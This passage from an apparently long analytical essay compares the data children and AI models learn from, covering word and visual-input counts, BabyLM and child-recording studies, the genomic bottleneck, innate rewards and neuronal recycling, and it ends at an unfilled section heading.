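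Byrnes expects that most of the data could be videos, books and virtual environments, which a computer can take in faster than a person can. A little physical experience could come at the end. One or two full-length training runs and many smaller experiments might be enough. Byrnes gives at least a 25% chance that developers would have reliable industrial-scale systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

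So Byrnes and the defenders of the weak form can agree on roughly how much data AGI will need while disagreeing about whether engineers can match evolution. But Byrnes's figure follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Byrnes adopts for the sake of argument and doesn't fully believe. Those assumptions don't specify how long it will take to find the algorithm. They also attribute most of the child's advantage to the algorithm, whereas Byrnes expects programmers to write their own reward function, which defines success for the learner. If children learn quickly partly because evolution gave them useful interests, a machine with cruder rewards might need more data than a child does.

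### How much of the design search already does

Several commenters on Byrnes's post objected that machine learning differs from aeronautics because automated search already does much of the design. The developers of GPT-3 wrote a fairly simple training program, and the training produced a model that could read an article and answer questions about it, using a procedure that no programmer wrote.

Byrnes replied that this kind of learning is too shallow for AGI. GPT-3 held what it had just read in temporary activity without changing its parameters, and Byrnes thinks nobody could learn linear algebra that way, because too many new ideas build on one another. One commenter suggested that a model could instead store what it learned in an external memory. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes still argues that language models are not AGI and points to large gaps in how they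 plan and carry out long projects. Those gaps have been narrowing, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Another commenter pointed out that an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had already rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, to go into what would probably be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that the search could reach the standard method. Byrnes still expects such searches to play a part, and allows that a few more might be enough to reach AGI.

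They also disagreed about how fast an algorithm would run if a search had found it and nobody understood it. Byrnes expected it to be slower than a human-designed equivalent, possibly by orders of magnitude, because programmers could not fit it to the hardware. A commenter put the slowdown at well under tenfold, because developers can choose a network that suits their chips before the search begins.

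AI laboratories now use AI systems for a growing share of their research, which gives them another way to search for better learning algorithms. Such a system can propose a change to an algorithm, write the code, run the test and investigate why the result fell short. It works more like Byrnes's programmers than like natural selection, and a laboratory can run many copies at once. Slow tests remain an obstacle, because a new learner still has to train before anyone can tell how well it learns. But where small, short experiments are informative, progress could be much faster than with human researchers alone. That makes it riskier to assume, as the weak form does, that engineers will not match evolution by the time they build the first AGI.

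## How much data children and machines learn from

The weak form predicts that the first AGI will need at least C, a childhood's worth of data. The words in C are a tiny fraction of what language models already train on, but the signals from the eye may amount to more data than all the text in a leading model's training data.

### Counting words

In 2023 Frank estimated rough bounds on how much language a person takes in. In a talkative home, the people around a child say about a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by the age of five and more than 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year, so a well-read 20-year-old might reach 400 million. In a home with little talk, they say closer to 100,000 words a month, and a 20-year-old who doesn't read may have taken in only about 30 million words.

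The round figures most people quote fall within these bounds. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, put the number of words a child encounters by age 13 at 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood.

Developers of large open models report training on far more data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, which is 200,000 times Patel's count for one person. Patel estimates that frontier models in general train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel's millionfold gap comes from the upper part of that range. To hear even one trillion words, a baby would have to listen to 2,000 words a second, day and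 night, until the age of 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*.

### Counting what the eye sends to the brain

Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated the visual part in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow along the optic nerves at about 20 million bytes a second:

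16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, yet the four-year-old has received 57 times as many bytes. LeCun concludes that people get most of their knowledge by observing the world and acting in it, and that no intelligence can appear without such contact, though a simulated world might be enough. Fridman objected that language is already very compressed. The sentence "glass breaks when it falls" takes less than 30 bytes, while a video showing the same thing might take millions.

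The 2026 essay on dissolving the sample-efficiency gap, which gave the zebra example, extends LeCun's calculation to the age of 12 and changes three of the inputs:

- **The rate per nerve fibre.** LeCun's figure amounts to 10 bytes a second for each of two million fibres. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate by showing films of natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas and recording from the cells that feed the optic nerve. Different types of cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average. The essay uses 10 bits, an eighth of LeCun's figure.
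- **The second eye.** Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding 20% to the first.
- **The text.** Training sets have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. A token takes 16 bits to store but carries only about 4 bits of information, because much of any text is predictable from the words around it.

A 12-year-old has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds. The totals are then

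10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

for the child's vision, and

4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

for the text. The child is still ahead, but by a factor of 15. LeCun's original inputs would have given about 170 at the same age.

LeCun has also lowered his estimate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version, in which a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The corrected rate gives nearly the same result for a four-year-old, about 9 × 10¹³ bytes.

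The factor of 15 probably overstates how much data the child receives. Koch and colleagues treated every retinal cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. The retinal figure also includes repeated sights, such as the same bedroom wall every morning, whereas the text figure excludes whatever a reader could have predicted.

The result also depends on where along the visual pathway we count the bits. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex, and 100 or fewer reach awareness. (The essay's figure for what leaves the retina, taken from Koch and colleagues, is ten times as high.) If we count at the cortex, a 12-year-old has received far less data than a language model.

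Counting tokens doesn't settle the comparison, because there is no agreed rate for converting a second of vision into tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, or between tens and a few thousand per waking second. To match a corpus of 40 trillion tokens by age 12, a child would need 200,000 a second. According to the essay, the child's sensory stream plausibly does match that corpus.

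The table compares these counts with a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, except in the row for LeCun's 2024 estimate, which uses 10 trillion.

| What is counted | Person | Text corpus | Person relative to corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 20, low and high bounds | 3 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10⁸ words | 4 × 10¹³ tokens | 1/1,300,000 to 1/100,000 |
| Words by adulthood, Patel | 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 4 × 10¹³ tokens | 1/200,000 |
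| All senses by adulthood, Patel | about 10¹¹ tokens | 4 × 10¹³ tokens | 1/400 |
| Vision by age 4, LeCun in 2024 | 9.2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 57 times |
| Retinal output by age 12, against text as stored | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits | 4 times |
| Retinal output by age 12, against the information in text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 15 times |
| Input to the visual cortex by age 12 | 2 × 10¹² bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1/80 |
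| Visual awareness by age 12 | 2 × 10¹⁰ bits or fewer | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1/8,000 or less |

### Whether the comparison is fair

The essay argues that most of the gap comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on their experience by redrawing a simple video game. They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, and rotated the screen so that gravity pulled sideways. When they hid the main visual cues all at once, people's finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players said they resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes barely affected a learning program on a similar game, because it had no earlier experience of objects such as ladders to draw on.

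Comparing children and models by word count is unfair in a similar way. A child hears "cup" while holding one and has known for months what cups do, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from the words around it. After pretraining, a model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example, which looks much more like a child learning the word "zebra". Frank adds that researchers tend to give children simple tasks with a lot of help and language models complex reasoning problems, so some of the gap may come from the tests.

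Patel and Byrnes think that a large gap remains after these corrections. Even if the trillions of pretraining tokens merely make up for evolution, Patel argues, AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a pretrained model to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reply to the essay, Byrnes pointed out that nobody can take a known general-purpose algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but doubted that they would look very different from current ones.

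Both sides have good evidence, but about different kinds of learning. Pretrained models can very quickly learn a small pattern that fits into one conversation. Patel's examples are professional skills, such as drafting securities filings, which a model must perform reliably across thousands of cases. Better priors have closed much of the gap for small patterns, but much less of it for professional skills.

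### People who see or hear less

Patel and Byrnes both argue that the volume of sensory data does not explain children's advantage, because people who receive much less of it are no less capable. People born blind, and deafblind people, grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from tasks that require the missing sense.

How far this lowers C depends on what share of sensory data comes through the eyes. Byrnes, working from memory, puts that share at over 99%. By that estimate, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits through the other senses, roughly a seventh of the information in a frontier text corpus. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might together supply as much as vision, in which case the blind child has still received about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains.

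Patel similarly argues that deaf people who communicate through sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet are fully intelligent. This argument is less convincing because Patel gives no count of the signs they see, and a deaf child whose family signs may watch conversation all day.

The evidence from blind people weakens LeCun's byte-count argument more than his broader claim. A blind child can still pick things up, drop them, bump into them and ask about them, and so has plenty of interaction with the world. That interaction may be essential even if most of the bits that usually come with it are not.

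Byrnes's second objection to the essay's figures is that if the count for a child includes vision, the count for a frontier model should include the images and video in its training data as well as the text. Byrnes guesses that this would add a lot, but doesn't know how much. The corrected estimate for both eyes, 12 million bits a second, is in the range of a high-definition video stream. About 55,000 hours of such video would contain as much data as a 12-year-old's eyes have sent to the brain, and a large video site holds far more than that. The video would still differ from the child's experience in an important way, because a child decides where to look and sees the results of its actions.

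### Training models on a child's ration of words

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a model about as many words as a child gets and testing what it learns. BabyLM has run such a contest every year since 2023, with main tracks that allow 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited entrants to ten passes over the data, but they set no limit on computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Gul, Cotterell and colleagues announced a further track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

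*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best of these models with others of similar scale. A common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanked-out words. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and the majority verdict of a group scores 96%.

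If every tenfold increase in data kept adding five points to GPT-BERT's BLiMP score, the model would reach 90% at well under a billion words and 96% at about 10 billion. Children have adult-like grammar by about the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. On this crude extrapolation, the model needs between ten and a few hundred times as much language as a child to do equally well on BLiMP, rather than the million times as much that the raw counts suggest.

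The extrapolation fails for the constructions that interest linguists most. Some of these are so rare in speech to children that many linguists think children must be born with some knowledge that helps them learn them. GPT-2, a small, older model design from OpenAI, scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from these models do not show whether a learner without built-in knowledge of language can acquire syntax from as many words as a child receives.

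The contest is also easier than childhood in some ways. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words trains on a billion words in total. The organisers of the early contests defended repetition by arguing that people can go back over language they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating the two as equivalent. Much of the text also differs from what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first contest's data was developmentally plausible, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. GPT-BERT's developers mixed in educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text written by a much larger model, and only about 10% of their data was speech to children. The count of 100 million words leaves out the trillions of tokens used to train the model that wrote the synthetic text.

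Training language models more like children has not reliably improved them. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Many entrants have tried presenting simple sentences before difficult ones, with no consistent benefit. The Transmitter reports that in 2024, when the contest first offered pictures along with the text, no team beat the organisers' own baseline models. So the contests haven't yet confirmed that sensory data is what language models lack, though captioned pictures are a poor substitute for handling real objects.

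### Models that learn from one child's surroundings

A handful of studies use recordings from children's own homes. The best known concerns Sam, a child who occasionally wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a simple model on 61 hours of the footage, about 1% of Sam's waking life over that period. They paired still frames with what people were saying at the time. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, the model could choose the right picture out of four for a word such as "ball" about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It also recognised many objects in pictures from other sources. It was good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room", and the tests covered only nouns for visible things. Still, a model with no built-in rules about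 language learned some word meanings from very little data when the words came with pictures.

Models learn less from transcripts alone. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on speech recorded in 20 English-speaking homes where children aged 6 to 36 months wore cameras. Each home supplied between 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. On a grammar test that uses simple words, where chance is 50%, the GPT-2 models averaged 55% when trained on one family's speech and 67% when trained on speech from all 20. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, they stayed at 50% regardless of how much of the speech they were trained on. Scores also differed by several points between models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families.

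The failure on world knowledge supports the essay's complaint about word counts. Toddlers know that a ball rolls and a block doesn't, but they don't seem to learn this from what their parents say, since parents rarely mention it. Feng and colleagues also tried replacing real speech with up to 200 million words of children's dialogue written by GPT-4, and scores rose steadily on all their tests. The researchers suggest that this dialogue may be richer and more varied than real talk at home.

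For *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) took 100,000 words of speech from each of 16 children's homes, an amount a child hears in three days to a month. They trained 144 models, nine per child, and tested each on new speech from every home. All 16 children's models predicted speech from their own home better than speech from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from a model's training sample. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words produced much the same pattern. At this scale, the models seem to learn mainly which words a household uses. Mixing speech from several homes helped them predict speech in general, but didn't clearly improve their grammar.

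### Why children speed up

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, finds that sample efficiency changes a great deal during early childhood, whereas the comparisons so far treat it as fixed. The study uses records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. On at least three occasions, each child's parents had ticked off the words the child could say.

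Frank models each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. The probability that child i says word j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where θᵢ = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t / a₀) + log H

Here δⱼ is the difficulty of the word, ξᵢ is the child's basic efficiency, t is the child's age relative to a reference age a₀, and H is a constant for waking hours. If the exponent κ is 1, an hour of language adds as much at age two as at age one. If κ is larger, later hours add more.

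The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records. With κ at 10.6, the odds that a child says a given word rise about 1,500-fold when the child's age doubles, instead of twofold. Frank illustrates this with a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who repeats "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Some of the analysis followed a single model through training, and some compared separate models that had learned from samples of between half a million and 24 million words. In both cases κ stayed close to 1. This is what the usual scaling law for language models predicts:

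L = E + B / D^β

L is the model's error, E is the error that no amount of data can remove, D is the amount of data, and B and β are constants. Each doubling of D removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so the model never gets better at learning from the next million words.

The children's acceleration has several possible causes. Memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, and the words a child already knows help with guessing new ones. The exponent tracks age, so it can't separate the effects of maturation from those of learning to learn. Parents also reported only the words children said, so some of the acceleration may reflect better pronunciation rather than better understanding. The models had no access to what the children saw or did. For these reasons, Frank offers acceleration as a candidate explanation of the gap.

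The result supports the unfair-comparison view's idea that a good prior makes learning fast, since a three-year-old plainly has a better prior than a one-year-old. But it also creates a problem for that view, because much of this prior develops after birth, as the child hears a few tens of millions of words, and the models did not develop anything comparable from a similar amount of speech. Language models do learn to pick things up from a few examples, but typically only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

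### Which minimum the weak form sets

By 2020 at the latest, developers had trained models on more than the minimum number of words. By Frank's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released that year, on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, 2,500 times Patel's count for an adult. The BabyLM models, trained with current methods on close to C words, still miss points of grammar that a five-year-old has mastered.

If C is the information that leaves the retina, text-only training may not have reached C. Closing a fifteenfold gap with text alone would take about 600 trillion tokens. Few developers would try, since they can add images and video instead.

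The argument for a sensory minimum concerns the least data that can produce an adult's competence, so its defenders also have to use figures for the children who receive the least, rather than an average. The word count should therefore be closer to 30 million than 200 million, and the sensory data should be what a blind or deafblind child receives. The two guesses for a blind child differ by a factor of 100, with one well below the size of a frontier text corpus and the other well above it.

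## What evolution gave the human learner

If evolution gave children a head start in learning, almost all of it had to fit into the genome, which is small enough to rule out some versions of this explanation.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair takes one of four forms, so it can carry 2 bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) multiplies these to get the genome's capacity:

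3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes

The human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, but this counts a full byte for each base pair, which needs only two bits. The correction strengthens Patel's point that a trained model would not fit in the genome. At two bytes each, a leading model's 5 trillion or so parameters take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times what the genome can hold.

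The genome is even smaller in comparison with the brain's own wiring. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and it leaves out the strength of each connection. Very small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a full table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

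So people can inherit only rules for growing a brain, not a stored copy of a trained one. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on each cell's surface to determine which kinds of cell it will connect to. Zador calls the need to fit the brain's design into so little DNA the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that it helps, because it favours general rules over details that matter in only one situation. Evolution could have produced a larger genome if that had been useful, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

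A short rule can save a learner a lot of data. Many image-recognition networks apply the same feature detectors to every part of a picture, an idea partly inspired by research on the visual cortex. Sharing detectors this way takes very little code, and the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

### Simulated inheritance

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works from the start. Their main network, which read handwritten digits, had about 636,000 parameters. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, served as the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the main network, it calculated how strongly to connect them, so it could generate the whole network one connection at a time. The researchers trained the main network for a while, adjusted the genome to reproduce the trained connections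 as closely as possible, and used it to generate a new main network. They repeated this 500 times.

The final genome produced a network that read 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own. Guessing would score 10%, and full training gave 98%. Even a genome of about 600 parameters gave 79%. A network for a simple video game kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers compressed it about 3,500-fold. These results make Patel's comparison of sizes less conclusive, because a trained network may contain much less information than its parameters could hold. But a network that plays one simple game has very little to store compared with a model trained on trillions of words.

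The compressed networks started out competent but didn't learn faster. On a set of colour photographs, they improved at the same rate as networks that started from random settings, keeping only their initial lead. A genome sometimes sped up learning on a different task. One developed on photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes over the data to one, as did copying all the original connections. But one developed on handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise types of clothing. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated from a small genome cope better than directly trained ones as tasks become more complex.

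In Shuvaev's method, whatever the main network learned went back into the genome, which is not how animals evolve. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, avoided this. In each generation they trained a population of networks briefly and selected those that performed best afterwards. The offspring inherited the settings their parents had before training, with small random changes, so selection could favour networks that learned well without passing on what they had learned.

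Without further training, the evolved networks did no better than the baseline. In one task, which was to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps, networks evolved for 2,000 generations averaged about 5 steps and untrained networks about 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the evolved networks chose the same direction as successful networks somewhat more often than chance would predict, which Midler and Pan Vazquez take as a sign of hidden learning.

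The benefit of selection was clearer on another task, in which networks had to match eight plants and animals to their attributes (a canary can fly, for example). A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes over the data to learn this, and one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved network couldn't do the task before training, but it learned about ten times as fast.

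This is only indirect evidence about sample efficiency, since both networks learned from the same small data set and the evolved one needed fewer passes over it. The researchers also selected and tested the networks on the same task, so the evolved ones may have been quick to learn only that task. Finally, each offspring inherited a setting for every connection, but the human genome is too small to store a setting for every connection in the brain.

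### Knowledge of objects and animals

The bottleneck leaves room for some knowledge about the world, such as that it contains solid objects and other animals. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured which parts of this knowledge matter most to adults by redrawing a video game to hide familiar cues. The player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an enemy, fetch a key and reach a door without instructions. A different group of 120 people played each version.

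| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures that hide where a player can stand or climb | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins and ice cream in place of dangers | 6.1 |
| Hidden surfaces, with every platform and ladder also looking different | 7.6 |
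| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with 3 in the original. Their average time of 20 minutes may be too low, because many gave up.

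The single changes that slowed players most kept them from relying on general regularities, such as that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Players slowed less when they couldn't use specific knowledge, such as what a ladder is for.

Even so, prior knowledge of this kind didn't account for most of people's advantage over a machine. On a smaller game, the researchers compared people with a learning program rewarded for curiosity. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 when the pictures gave no clue to what things were or did. The program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the clues halved people's advantage, but they were still about 600 times as efficient as the program. Some of the remaining advantage could come from knowledge people could still use, such as that objects fall or that the left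 arrow key moves a character left.

The experiment also can't separate what the players inherited from what they learned in childhood. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but a tendency to investigate whatever stands out from the background could be innate or learned in the first few months of life.

Researchers can separate inherited from learned behavior in animals by controlling what the young experience. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing a face and still preferred faces when they first saw them. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own species. In many cases the animal inherits a framework and learns the details. When young rats first leave the nest, their brains immediately start to form a map of the surroundings, but they have to form a new map for each new place. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after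 birth, but they must learn which face belongs to whom.

### Brain architecture and the learning rule

Evolution may instead have supplied a good layout for the brain. Encoding this layout would take little DNA, because the cortex seems to consist of many copies of a similar circuit. Zador notes that the areas for vision and hearing have similar wiring, which suggests that the design suits many kinds of data.

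People share much of this layout with other mammals. Patel's *Adam Marblestone*, an interview from December 2025, compares a simpler animal's cortex to a six-layer network and the human cortex to an eight-layer one, which would take only a small change to the code. Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at Google DeepMind, thinks a small number of genes could have enlarged the cortex and perhaps added the connections between hearing and memory that language needs. If so, the basic layout alone can't explain why people learn so much more than mice do. The explanation would have to include the brain's size, a few late changes, or what people use their brains to learn.

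The learning rule, which determines how connections change with experience, is another candidate. Most artificial networks use backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses. Marblestone raises the possibility that each area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns only to predict the next token. A child who sees a dog bark could then learn to expect a bark on seeing a dog and a dog on hearing a bark. The child would learn more from the same experience, though Marblestone stresses that this is speculation.

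A learning rule could be short enough to fit easily into the genome, so the bottleneck is no argument against this candidate. Engineers may still take a long time to find the rule, because there are many possible short rules. A rule that works well in nerve cells also might not suit a computer. The brain relies on slow, noisy signals that mostly travel between neighbouring cells, and its rule may be a way around problems that computer chips don't have.

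### Innate rewards

Marblestone guesses that evolution's main contribution was the set of goals that learning serves. A language model has only one goal in pretraining, but Marblestone suspects that the brain has many, which apply to different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages. For instance, a baby who enjoys faces and voices will seek out the experiences most useful for learning to talk.

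Such goals can take up very little space in the genome. Marblestone explains this with a theory from Byrnes, which distinguishes a part of the brain that learns, mainly the cortex, from a part that steers it with fixed responses, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Suppose the steering part makes a person flinch when something small and dark scurries towards them. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch, and they can use what the cortex has learned about the world. Eventually, hearing someone mention a spider is enough to make the person uneasy. The genome has to specify only the flinch and the wiring for learning to predict it, because the person learns about spiders from experience.

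Patel likens each innate reward to a line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters would take up 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome's capacity. This would explain how so little DNA could make such a large difference to learning.

Surveys of cell types in the mouse brain provide some evidence for the proposal, since they have found far more kinds of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex. Marblestone reasons that fixed circuits need many cell types because the cells have to recognise the right partners without learning. But nobody knows what most of these circuits do. The hypothalamus also regulates body temperature, thirst and hormones, and many of its cell types may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex.

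In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, Sutskever recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions give people a built-in sense of how well things are going, which lets them correct themselves long before they see the final result. For example, a learner driver who feels the car drifting knows something is wrong without having to crash. The case is better evidence about decisions than about learning, though, because the man had grown up with normal emotions and kept the abilities he had acquired.

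There are other reasons to doubt that rewards explain most of the gap. Mice have innate rewards too, so the rewards people share with them can't account for what people learn and mice don't. Marblestone points to human social instincts, which encourage people to learn from their elders instead of working everything out for themselves. Those instincts may explain how people acquire a culture, but it is less obvious why they would help someone learn algebra from a few examples. The program Dubey and colleagues tested had a reward for curiosity and still needed 4 million key presses, although a single reward is a poor substitute for a whole set. Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, attributes more of the gap to the brain's learning algorithm than to its rewards.

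### Skills too new for evolution

Sutskever argues that people have a better general method of learning, rather than a complicated prior for each subject. He accepts that evolution may have helped people a great deal with seeing, hearing and moving, since their ancestors needed these abilities for many millions of years. He says that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But this evolutionary help doesn't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming well.

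Natural selection has had little time to work on these skills. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, dates the invention of reading to about 5,000 years ago, or roughly 200 generations. Most people's ancestors couldn't read for most of that time. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* puts the world's literacy rate in 1800 at 12%. Programming as an occupation is less than a century old. Sutskever also includes language in the argument, but it is a weaker example because speech is much older than writing and Zador thinks inherited circuits may help children learn language.

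It is harder to say how quickly people learn the newer skills. Children need years of lessons to read fluently or do algebra, and those lessons build on what they learned before starting school. Sutskever's evidence is mostly informal. He describes two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. He compares today's models to the first. The comparison is plausible, but the example implies that people differ greatly in how efficiently they learn a new skill, so evidence from the quickest students may not apply to everyone.

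The main reply to Sutskever is that people learn new skills by reusing old abilities. Neuroscientists call this the neuronal recycling hypothesis. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes how written words compete with faces and objects for space in the visual cortex as a child learns to read. Ventura points out that the area for recognising words is in a consistent place across readers. That part of the brain is already good at seeing fine detail and has direct connections to the language areas.

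Even animals that don't read seem to have some of the brain structures that reading requires. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* traces the recognition of letters and words to a visual area that exists in untrained monkeys. It also describes a similar proposal for arithmetic, in which exact calculation builds on a sense of approximate quantity that all primates may share.

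Children's understanding of fractions fits this proposal. *Developmental Changes in Nonsymbolic and Symbolic Fractions Processing* compared American second-graders, who had not yet had lessons on fractions, with fifth-graders, who had. The younger children could already quickly compare proportions shown without numerals, and this engaged a brain region that responds to quantity. In the older children, written fractions engaged much the same region. The evidence on programming supports the reply less well. Reading code draws on the same brain areas as formal logic, but formal logic is itself learned, and evolution can hardly have prepared people for it directly.

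Recycling weakens Sutskever's inference, because a new skill can rely mostly on abilities that evolved long before it. People also invented writing and numerals for their own use and probably kept the versions that were easiest to learn, so readers' brains may not have had to adapt to the alphabet.

But the studies show where in the brain a new skill ends up, not how much data the older ability saved. The older ability also doesn't have to be innate. Artificial networks trained on other visual tasks can develop a sense of number, so a child might acquire one by learning to see. And a brain that can use its visual system for reading and its sense of quantity for algebra must be good at adapting the abilities it already has. That flexibility may be a large part of the general learning ability that Sutskever has in mind.

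The two explanations have different consequences for the weak form. If people rely mostly on old abilities, a machine will need those abilities before it can learn new skills as quickly, and a child's experience is only one possible source of them. If people rely mostly on a better method of learning, engineers are missing something compact enough to fit in the genome. Sutskever thinks they can find it, since people are proof that such a method exists. But he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case a machine might need much more computing power to learn from as little data, even with the right method.

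## Methods that let machines learn from less data

Engineers have cut the data that machines need for some tasks by a factor of hundreds. Some programs learn a simulator of a game and practise inside it. Other methods give a network a useful prior before its main training. The largest pretrained models can work out some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

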